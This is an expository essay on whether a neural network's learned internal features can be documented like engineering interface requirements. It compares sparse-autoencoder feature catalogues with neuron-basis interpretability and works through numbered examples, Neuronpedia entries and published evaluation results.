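# Can the Learned Internal Features of a Neural Network Be Documented as Engineering Artifacts?

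## What documenting an internal feature would require

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what the network computes. The network produces many intermediate numbers between input and output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, have found that some of these numbers track recognisable properties, such as a curve in a picture, a passage in French or a mention of a particular bridge. These properties are usually called features. Engineers who work with other kinds of components document what passes between them so that others can check it, build on it and notice when it changes. It is an open question whether anyone can do this for the features a network has learned.

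### An ordinary interface requirement

An interface requirement is a checkable statement of what one part of a system must supply to another. Suppose a car's brake controller needs the speed of the front left wheel from a sensor made by an outside supplier. The requirement, with invented figures, might read, "The sensor shall send the signal WheelSpeed_FL in kilometres per hour, over the range 0 to 300, every 10 milliseconds, within 1 kilometre per hour of the true speed." Engineers could test this by putting the sensor on a rig, spinning a wheel at known speeds and comparing the readings.

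The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement of a need with its constraints and conditions. The standard and the International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) define the same nine criteria for a good requirement: necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct, and conforming to an approved pattern. "Unambiguous" means that all intended readers can interpret the statement only one way. "Singular" means one capability or quality per statement, so a careful engineer would break the wheel-speed sentence into several. "Verifiable" means that somebody can show that the part meets the requirement, to the satisfaction of whoever approves the part. In an example from the software vendor Modern Requirements, "Increase website speed" is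 not verifiable, but "Increase website loading speed by 1 second" is. The guide's rules also call for a unit and a range for each quantity, and for explicit timing in place of words like "eventually".

An interface control document gathers such statements for one boundary. According to NASA's training manual on the subject, the document's purpose is to make sure that flight subsystems fit together and work after assembly. BSI's *Space systems subsystems or units to spacecraft interface control document* excludes a unit's functions and performance, on the assumption that a separate technical specification covers them. Nobody has written such a specification for a learned feature, so a single record would have to cover the feature's interface, functions and performance.

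### What machine learning documents already

Datasheets, model cards, and feature stores document machine learning systems, but they don't describe the features a network learns internally. A datasheet records who collected a dataset, how, and for what uses. A model card gives the intended use and measured performance of a whole model. A feature store keeps definitions and versions of "features" in the older sense of the word, the variables that engineers feed into models.

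Requirements for learned systems also mostly leave out the model's internal features. In *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer (2024) collected 58 quality requirements from the literature and merged them into 33. The list includes the origin of the training data, the delay before a prediction, retrainability and fairness. None of the 33 concerns what a particular unit inside the model stands for. The nearest is explainability, which they define by whether users can understand the system's results.

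Aviation engineers have looked most closely at what the documentation of a neural network lacks. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers trace each requirement through the design to the source code and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this tracing fails for a trained network because no requirements document specifies the weights. The paper quotes CoDANN II, a 2021 report by the company Daedalean and the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A network whose weights no longer change can run deterministically, which weakens the paper's further argument that networks do not reliably return the same output for the same input. The roadmap of the American regulator, the FAA, accordingly separates "learned" AI from AI that is still learning.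 The real gap is that no engineer can name the requirement a given weight exists to satisfy.

The European response was to extend the development process. Classical engineering follows a V, down from requirements to implementation and back up through verification. The EASA reports turn the V into a W by adding steps for managing data, training the model and verifying the training. These steps produce records about the network but don't describe its internals. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still lists traceability from operating assumptions down to the network as a key challenge.

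Some networks do not need an internal description. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a check that runs through every allowed input in discrete steps, compares each answer with a formal ground truth and corrects the remaining errors. This verifies the behaviour completely, so there is no need to look inside the network. The method requires a list of the inputs and the right answer for each, and *RBT4DNN* (2025) identifies camera images and similar data as an obstacle to writing such specifications. *Spec2Weights* (2026) has a language model write a small network directly from a specification, with a certificate of the inputs on which it is exact, so those weights have a design behind them. A large network trained on text or images has no such design, and its inputs cannot be listed, so a record of its internals could add something.

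### Neurons, directions and superposition

The first difficulty is deciding which internal object to record. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, such as one word in a sentence. A neuron is one hidden unit, which supplies one number in that list. With two neurons, an activation is a point on a plane, and the neurons' outputs are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. A direction is an arrow in this space. Multiplying the matching coordinates of the activation and the arrow, then adding the results, measures how far the activation points along the arrow. A single neuron is the special case of an arrow that lies along an axis.

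Two features fit comfortably on two neurons, one to each axis. A third has to share. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case in which three arrows stand 120 degrees apart. With illustrative labels, and with outputs that may be negative, the activations are these:

| Feature present, at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text is in French | 1 | 0 |
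| Text mentions a dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Text is computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A purely French activation measures 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three arrows. If the next step is a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the results become 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If the text is French and also mentions a dog, the two activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the same procedure finds both features at half their true strength. If all three features are equally present, their activations cancel to 0 and 0. The activation is the same when none of them is present, so no method of reading it can tell the two cases apart.

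Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions. The features interfere with each other, but networks can tolerate this because most features are rare and seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store features this way. In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear version kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. Networks with a ReLU at the output learned to store more than 5 when the features were sufficiently rare. Larger layers can store far more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

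An entry for neuron 1 in the table would have to mention French, dogs and code, so it would fail the test of singularity. Entries for the three arrows would pass, but nothing in the network marks where the arrows are, so somebody has to find them. A neuron that responds to several features also does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular arrows turn by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the arrows do not overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

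### What counts as a feature

There is no agreed definition of a feature, and *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three. The first is any function of the input, but this would include an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car". The second is any property that people can understand, which excludes properties that a network has discovered but people don't yet understand. The third, which the paper loosely adopts, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition is useful for theory but doesn't suit documentation, because an inspector cannot check it on the network being documented.

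Usage varies even more in practice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four current uses of the word "feature": a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit, meaning a subnetwork that causes some behaviour. Two teams could each list "the features" of the same layer and have no items in common. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses a much narrower definition, a single direction with a specific function, and expresses doubt that every mechanism breaks down into such units.

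A feature may not even be a single direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah considers features that occupy several dimensions. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week look more like one continuous shape than seven separate items. Olah adds that definitions should stay fluid while research continues, which is sensible for researchers but makes a standard harder to write.

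To avoid confusion, an entry for a learned feature needs separate fields for the thing inside the network and the property it represents. People use "feature" for both, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In a wheel sensor, the vehicle is a voltage on a wire and the content is the speed of the wheel, and engineers don't confuse the two.

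### A blank entry and five questions

Set beside the sensor, the blank entry looks like this:

| Field | Wheel-speed sensor | Internal feature |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signal name and connector pin | Model, layer, and the neuron or direction concerned |
| Label | Speed of the front left wheel | Short description of the property represented |
| Range and reading | 0 to 300 km/h, read from the signal | Scale of values, how to read them, and the level that counts as firing |
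| Timing | Every 10 ms | Input positions at which to read it |
| Tolerance | Within 1 km/h | Rates of false alarms and misses on a stated dataset |
| Effect | Input to the brake controller | Change in output when someone switches it off or turns it up |
| Test | Spin rig at known speeds | Procedure and pass mark for each claim above |
| Version | Part revision | Model version, and date of the last retest |

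The table needs to include the method used to read each feature. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two rare features share one dimension. A ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear reading explains at most half the variance of either. If an entry omits the method, one inspector could confirm the feature and another could declare it absent.

The two columns also differ in whether the entry or the thing it describes is at fault when they disagree, and no field records this. The sensor requirement came first, and the supplier built a part to meet it, so a mismatch is a fault in the sensor. INCOSE accordingly treats a requirement as an agreed obligation. A learned feature was not built to meet its entry, so a mismatch means the entry is wrong. Criteria such as "necessary" and "feasible" therefore barely apply. "Unambiguous", "complete", "singular" and "verifiable"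 still apply, and so does "correct", provided that it means faithful to the network rather than to a customer's need.

What carries over comes down to five questions.

1. Does the entry pick out a definite thing? The requirements checklist of PosoMAS, a software development process, includes a unique identifier so that people can refer to an item without confusion. A neuron has one from the start, its layer and position. A direction that some method has found has only the list of numbers the method returned, and a second run may return a different list.

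2. Can a reader tell from the entry when that thing fires? Anthropic's update separates two measures. Specificity is the chance that the property is present when the unit fires, and sensitivity is the chance that the unit fires when the property is present. A unit that fires only on French text, but on one French passage in ten, does well on the first and badly on the second. Labels can also be plainly wrong, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports of numerous automated ones.

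3. Can a reader tell what it does? A property may be readable from an activation although no later layer uses it. The field for effect therefore needs evidence from intervention, and a record of when the unit fires cannot fill it.

4. Does the catalogue cover the network? INCOSE applies completeness to whole sets of requirements as well as to single ones. A thousand accurate entries are no help to a reviewer if the fault lies in the part that nobody described.

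5. Does the entry survive change? Engineers fix a baseline, which ISO/IEC/IEEE defines as a formally approved version at a specific time, and manage changes against it. Developers retrain and adjust networks often, and after each update someone must find out which entries still hold.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from lowest to highest. At the first, an activation carries some information about the feature. At the second, a stated method can read the feature's value to a stated accuracy. The third requires recovering the feature's direction, the fourth requires replacing the activation with a reconstruction that leaves the network's behaviour intact, and the fifth requires changing behaviour through the claimed pathway by intervening. At the sixth, the account predicts effects that it was not fitted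 to. A feature's value can be readable while its direction remains unidentified, so the second question can be answered when the first cannot. None of the six levels covers whether a feature persists from one version of a model to the next, which matters far more to someone maintaining a product than to someone explaining a single network.

There are four competing views on how to fill in the entry, or whether to try. The first is to catalogue the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) took this approach and was published with a browsable list of features. The second is to document the network's own neurons, which already have fixed addresses. The third is to specify named concepts first and then build or test the network against them, for example with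 a concept bottleneck, a layer restricted to those concepts. The fourth is to keep no standing catalogue and examine the internals only when a particular question requires it.

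## The case for cataloguing features found by a learned dictionary

If a network stores its features as directions that share neurons, each entry in a list of its neurons would describe a mixture of features. Supporters of a learned dictionary propose training a second network to find the directions, and documenting those instead. People work out what each direction responds to after it is found, so they don't have to name the properties in advance. This matters for safety because a fault may come from a property that nobody would have thought to list.

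The method comes from image research in the 1990s, when researchers broke photographs down into sums of a few basic patterns and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. Barez and colleagues say this work gives them "fair confidence" that a dictionary can recover the directions, if each activation really is a sum of a few of them. They add that a dictionary can return readable units even without superposition. Readable units therefore don't prove the hypothesis, though a catalogue of them could be useful whether or not it is true.

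### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It handles one activation at a time, in four steps.

1. The encoder computes a score for every latent. Each latent has its own list of weights, which works like the arrows in the previous section: the encoder measures how far the activation points along it, then adds a constant called a bias.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The latents whose scores remain above zero are the active ones.
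3. The decoder rebuilds the activation. Each latent has a direction, and the decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by its score, then adds the results together with a second bias.
4. During training, a loss function adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty for having latents active. Training changes the weights, directions and biases to make this total smaller.

With x for the activation, f for the scores after the sparsity rule and x̂ for the reconstruction, the same steps are:

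f = σ(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty on f)

Here σ is the sparsity rule, E contains the encoder's weights, D contains the latents' directions, b and c are the biases, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. Some SAEs need no penalty because their sparsity rule limits the number of active latents.

An SAE has far more latents than the activation has numbers. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen language models. In Qwen3-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers and each SAE has about 64,000 latents. At most 50 or 100 latents can be active at once, depending on the version of the SAE.

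To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, suppose there are two neurons and three latents. Each latent's encoder weights are the same as its direction, and there are no biases. The activation is (1.2, 1.6), and the sparsity rule keeps only the highest score.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder's score | After the rule | Contribution to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is in French | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
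| Text mentions a dog | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Text is computer code | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |

The reconstruction is exact. Without the rule, all three latents would contribute and the decoder would return (2.4, 3.2), twice the right answer. A second solution, with French at 1.2, dog at 1.6 and code at zero, is also exact, and the activation alone can't show which is correct. The SAE uses code only because that takes one latent instead of two, so if the text was a French passage about a dog, the result is wrong. The method depends on the assumption that the solution with the fewest active latents is usually the true one.

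Three sparsity rules are common. Early SAEs, including the one that Bricken and colleagues trained, used a ReLU and a penalty of λ times the sum of the scores. If λ is 0.4, the penalty in the example is 0.8 for the code solution and 1.12 for the French-and-dog solution, so training favours code. But the penalty also makes the scores too low. Lowering the score for code from 2.0 to 1.8 adds a squared error of 0.04 but reduces the penalty by 0.08, so the SAE learns to output 1.8. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect. It would matter if an entry were meant to state a feature's strength.

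TopK, the rule in the table, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores unchanged. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent during training and sets any score below it to zero. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their scores, so understating an active latent's score does not reduce the penalty. In the example, a threshold of 1.8 on each latent would give the same result as keeping the highest score.

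McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, chose JumpReLU for Google DeepMind's SAEs partly because it let them penalize latents that fire too often. With a strong enough penalty, they could eliminate every latent that fired at more than 10% of input positions. This makes the catalogue entries tidier, since latents that fire rarely tend to be easier to interpret. It also means that no latent can fire every time a very common property, such as "the text is in English", is present.

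A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of an MLP block (the part of a layer that contains the neurons) from the block's input. Its latents describe a step of the computation, which makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another in a later layer.

### From a latent to an entry

Training produces numbered latents without names. To label one, researchers run a large collection of texts through the network and keep the passages on which the latent scores highest. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement that removes unrelated material by cutting words from each passage for as long as the latent keeps at least half its score. A language model then reads the passages and writes a short description of what they share. Another model can test the description by using it to predict where the latent fires.

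This procedure covers only the input side. To estimate a latent's effect on the output, researchers compare its direction with the direction that the network associates with each word in its vocabulary. This produces a list of words that the latent makes more likely to come next and a list of words that it makes less likely. The comparison is quick because it uses no text, but it covers only the latent's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

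Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of language models, has a page of this kind for each latent. The blank entry from the previous section can be filled in from its page on a latent in Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models:

| Field | Latent 10455 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Gemma 2 9B, output of layer 30, latent 10455 of 16,384 |
| Label | "high-scoring plays and statistics related to American football"; "scoring in sports"; "yard run or touchdowns" |
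| Range and reading | Score from the SAE's encoder, with JumpReLU; above zero at 0.097% of positions |
| Timing | Every token (a word or piece of a word) |
| Tolerance | No rates of false alarms or misses |
| Effect | Raises "touchdown" (0.61), "touchdowns" (0.54) and "score" (0.45); lowers "Clause" and "agent" (both −0.44) |
| Test | Readers can try their own text; no pass mark |
| Version | SAE for layer 30 with 16,384 latents, about 120 active on average; no retest date |

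The entry is strongest in specifying which latent it describes and how to measure it. Anyone with the model and the SAE can compute this latent's score for any text and get the same result, which isn't true of most descriptions of a network's internals. However, the index 10455 identifies the latent only within this SAE, and a new training run would number its latents afresh.

The label is weaker because its three versions, written by three language models, differ in scope. A goal in a soccer match counts as "scoring in sports" but has nothing to do with a yard run, so an inspector could not tell whether the latent ought to fire on it. The word list supports the narrower reading, since "touchdown" is at the top. But the list has the Chinese for "journal article" and the programming term "DataSnapshot" just below "scores", and both look like noise.

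Other entries are worse. One latent in Gemma 2 2B has a label about the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco, but Neuronpedia also lists labels for it about awards and sports teams with "Golden" in their names. Another, in layer 41 of Gemma 2 9B, has the label "terms related to specific types of content or categories in text", which would fit almost anything. A reader would learn more from Neuronpedia's list of the words this latent promotes most, which are "rrrrrrrr", "rrr" and "rrrr".

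The same procedure works on images. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a network that recognises types of aircraft, then labelled latents by looking at the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. Latent 3822 responds mainly to the struts between the wings of biplanes. Latent 2545 responds mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. An aviation engineer would name parts like these, and the labels record secondary responses as well as the main one. But Sharma chose the eight latents in the published table from the hundred most strongly activated ones partly because they were easy to interpret, so they show that good entries are possible but are weak evidence about the typical latent.

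### The catalogues that exist

Anthropic produced the best-known early catalogue. *Towards Monosemanticity* had studied a very small language model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in public use, and extracted millions of latents. The most famous one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The work answered the objection that SAEs would fail on a model of practical size. Its use as documentation was limited because Anthropic did not release the model's weights, so outsiders could read about a latent but could not compute its score on their own text.

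The large catalogues since then have mostly covered models with public weights. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope in July, with more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and some layers of the 27B version. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and contains millions of latents. The team later made a version for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

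Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each layer, with two dictionary sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) and two levels of sparsity. An engineer who wants "the features" of a single layer therefore has at least twelve lists to choose from, not counting the transcoders. Selected layers have more, including dictionaries with a million latents.

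The release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends the dictionaries with 262,000 latents and medium sparsity for studying a behavioural trait. For tracing a computation, it recommends transcoders and suggests that 16,000 latents may be the better choice because wider transcoders take so much compute to run. This is sensible advice for research tools, but it also means that a catalogue's contents depend on its intended use, whereas a car's parts list does not change with the mechanic's purpose.

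Qwen-Scope, from May, appears to be the largest release of 2026 so far. Its 14 groups of SAEs cover every layer of seven Qwen models. Multiplying the layers by the dictionary sizes gives more than 36 million latents. According to Alibaba Cloud, the developers trained the SAEs on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' training data.

Neuronpedia, which former Apple engineer Johnny Lin built, collects many of these releases. Its first SAEs were for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the public release of its code, along with four terabytes of data. The site now holds more than five terabytes and lets users search 50 million latents and other directions, either by the words in their labels or by entering text to see which ones fire. It hosts both Gemma Scopes, both Llama Scopes and Qwen-Scope, along with SAEs for newer open models such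 as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. It does not list the closed models that most people use, such as Claude and Gemini.

Neuronpedia is active, but SAEs are no longer its main subject. Since April 2026, the headlines on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, have been mostly about other tools, such as the natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's internal state directly into text without a fixed list of latents. New SAEs still appear, usually as the last item in a headline.

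### Claims and concessions

Supporters of this view differ in how much they claim. Google DeepMind (2025) compares Gemma Scope 2 to a microscope and hopes that researchers will use it to debug models and audit AI agents. This is a fairly modest claim, because a microscope can be useful without a complete or permanent record of what it shows. Deng and colleagues go further and call SAEs "reusable representation-level interfaces" for developing models. They mean that developers can read and adjust the features, and use them for more than one job. They don't mean an interface in the sense of an interface control document, since they state no tolerances or pass marks.

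Their evidence for reuse is considerable. One experiment dealt with models that lapse into Chinese while answering in another language. The score of a Chinese-language latent rises over the few tokens before the lapse. The team fine-tuned models with an extra penalty on such latents, and the share of answers with stray Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In an 8-billion-parameter model it fell less, from 0.96% to 0.66%. The team also used latents to detect toxic text, compare benchmarks and produce examples of bad behaviour for training.

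In most of these cases, though, the team did not use a catalogue. They found the Chinese latents by comparing scores on Chinese text with scores on text in other languages, which requires a dictionary but no written descriptions. The best evidence that the descriptions are useful comes from the team's work on safety training. They found safety-related latents that the existing training examples rarely activated, and had new examples written from the descriptions of those latents. Training with 4,000 of these examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72% for 4,000 synthetic safety examples written without that guidance. The descriptions must have contained some usable information for this to work, even if many were imprecise.

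The same paper has a good example of a label that needed correcting. Deng and colleagues found latents whose scores climb when a model gets stuck repeating itself. Suppressing them reduced the repetition and amplifying them caused it, so "endless repetition" seemed a reasonable label. But the same latents also fired in harmless cases, such as when a user asked the model to repeat a question, so they stood for repetition in general. The team had penalised the Chinese latents in training but decided not to penalise these, because doing so might have damaged the model's ability to repeat things on request. An engineer who trusted the first label could have penalised them anyway.

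McDougall and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. They also concede that SAEs introduce errors and miss features that larger dictionaries capture, and that a single latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a large one. A feature may also be spread over several layers, in which case an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it. To address this, the release includes dictionaries trained on several layers at once, but these require a lot of compute, and most cover only four layers of a model.

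These objections don't refute the case for cataloguing, whose supporters can reply that a catalogue with known gaps is better than none. A harder problem is finding someone to maintain the documentation. The Google DeepMind team wrote in its release post that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", although it hoped others would find the new set useful. Neuronpedia credits its SAEs for Gemma 4 to the researcher David Chanin, not Google DeepMind.

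## The case for documenting the network's own neurons

A latent's index identifies it only within one sparse autoencoder, so its entry is useless unless that autoencoder remains available. A neuron's address, such as "layer 28, neuron 2760", comes from the layout of the network itself, so anyone who has the network can find the neuron without training a second model. The address also stays the same when developers fine-tune the network, so researchers can compare the original and fine-tuned versions neuron by neuron, as Shone and Dunlap did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

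Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to make no sense. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used a rubric to score the neurons of a small one-layer model. The median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project that used a language model to explain neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

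Opinion began to shift in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits through neurons. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the argument to a wider audience in October. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In November, Goodfire published a companion study, and two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions with different methods.

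### How a SwiGLU neuron works

The neurons in these studies are of a type called SwiGLU, which is common in current language models. Each one has three vectors (lists of weights). It uses the gate vector and the up vector to read from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The third is the output vector, which the neuron adds back in some amount. With x for the residual stream at one token, and g, u and w for the gate, up and output vectors, the calculation is:

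neuron's output = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

amount added to the residual stream = neuron's output × w

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, with the formula SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. Some invented scores show the four possible cases:

| Gate score (g·x) | After SiLU | Up score (u·x) | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
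| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

In the first two rows, the gate is open and the neuron has a large effect. The sign of the up score determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts w. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately because they can have different functions. An entry for a SwiGLU neuron therefore needs two labels, one for each pole.

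The vector w is the same on every input and only its amount varies, which is why Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". This makes an entry's effect field easier to fill in than the field for when the neuron fires, because the effect starts from a fixed vector, while firing depends on everything earlier in the network.

### Goodfire's tests

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Each layer of the model has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

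They first tested how many neurons matter at once. At each layer, for each token, they kept the 320 strongest outputs among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a description can ignore most weak firings without leaving out much that matters, though it doesn't show that the remaining outputs make sense to a person. The team also found that neurons have most of their influence when their outputs are above their own 97th percentile or below their 3rd.

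They then looked at whether each neuron does one thing or several. They traced which earlier neurons drove a given firing and which later neurons used the result, and grouped firings with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things.

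Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

| Test | What a model did with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Estimated the neuron's output token by token, where it fires strongly | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off |
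| Synthesis | Wrote text meant to make the neuron fire | Stronger firing than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The detection result is the least demanding of these. Random passages rarely resemble the ones that make a neuron fire, so a vague description can do well. "Sports" would separate passages about touchdowns from random text almost as well as "touchdowns" would, failing only if the comparison included soccer reports. Simulation is harder because the description has to convey how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The 73% is a share of the maximum the researchers thought could be restored, not of all the damage, and it covers only strong firings. Even so, these results are much better than the 2023 ones, and Goodfire has published an online atlas of neurons.

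### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

Cammarata goes further than the companion study and estimates, from preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron poles have one dominant job, though many of these also have related minor jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The essay acknowledges that these numbers are rough. They depend on how weak a firing the auditor considers. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which an auditor could count as one job or three. The numbers also depend on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata had taken the estimate out of a draft but put it back because early reviewers felt unanchored without a number. In some smaller samples, when only strong firings are counted, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary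 mixtures. That share can include neurons with two related jobs, which would still need two sentences in their entries.

The essay's larger claim is that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In the circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

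InceptionV1's last layer was also famous for neurons that responded to apparently arbitrary mixtures of things. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, with one car neuron covering many kinds of car. Their neurons weren't the most mixed, as they should have been if a shortage of neurons forced the network to combine unrelated things.

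Cammarata proposes that the remaining odd mixtures arise through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

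This is good evidence that a tangled layer can have mundane causes, but it is weaker evidence about superposition in general, because reinterpreting one circuit in an image classifier doesn't change what *Toy Models of Superposition* found in small networks. One can also doubt the usual inference from messy neurons without accepting that neurons are clean. A comment on the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit may stand for a single coherent concept that the researcher doesn't know. Somebody who hadn't studied thermodynamics, for example, might see no pattern in a direction that tracks entropy.

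Other results favour units that span several neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to its architecture.

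That reply doesn't work as well for *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a language model designed so that only a few neurons can fire at once. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons from the contexts where it fired most strongly, then used the description to sort 20 new examples into firing and silent. The average accuracy was 0.866, which was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss. That implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary model, when guessing would give 0.5. The ordinary model's neurons may really have been muddled, but GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model and saw only the top examples, whereas Goodfire's agents could run experiments. Nobody has yet given the same neurons to both kinds of describer, so it's hard to say how much of the progress since 2023 is due to cleaner networks and how much to better tools.

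### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Most earlier work labelled a neuron by collecting the passages that make it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also looks at what the neuron contributes to the model's output, using a tool called the Jacobian lens.

Anthropic researchers introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words a vector in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Suppose someone nudges the residual stream slightly at one layer. The nudge passes through all the later layers and shifts the final residual stream, from which the model computes a score for each word. For small nudges the shift is roughly proportional to the nudge, so a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers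 average this matrix over many positions in a thousand prompts, which removes what is peculiar to any one context. With J for the averaged matrix at a neuron's layer, and V for the matrix that turns the final residual stream into word scores, the reading of a neuron is:

word scores = V · J · w

The highest-scoring words describe what the neuron adds. For the neuron's negative pole, −w replaces w. This reading uses J to estimate the effect through later layers, whereas Neuronpedia's word lists for latents leave J out.

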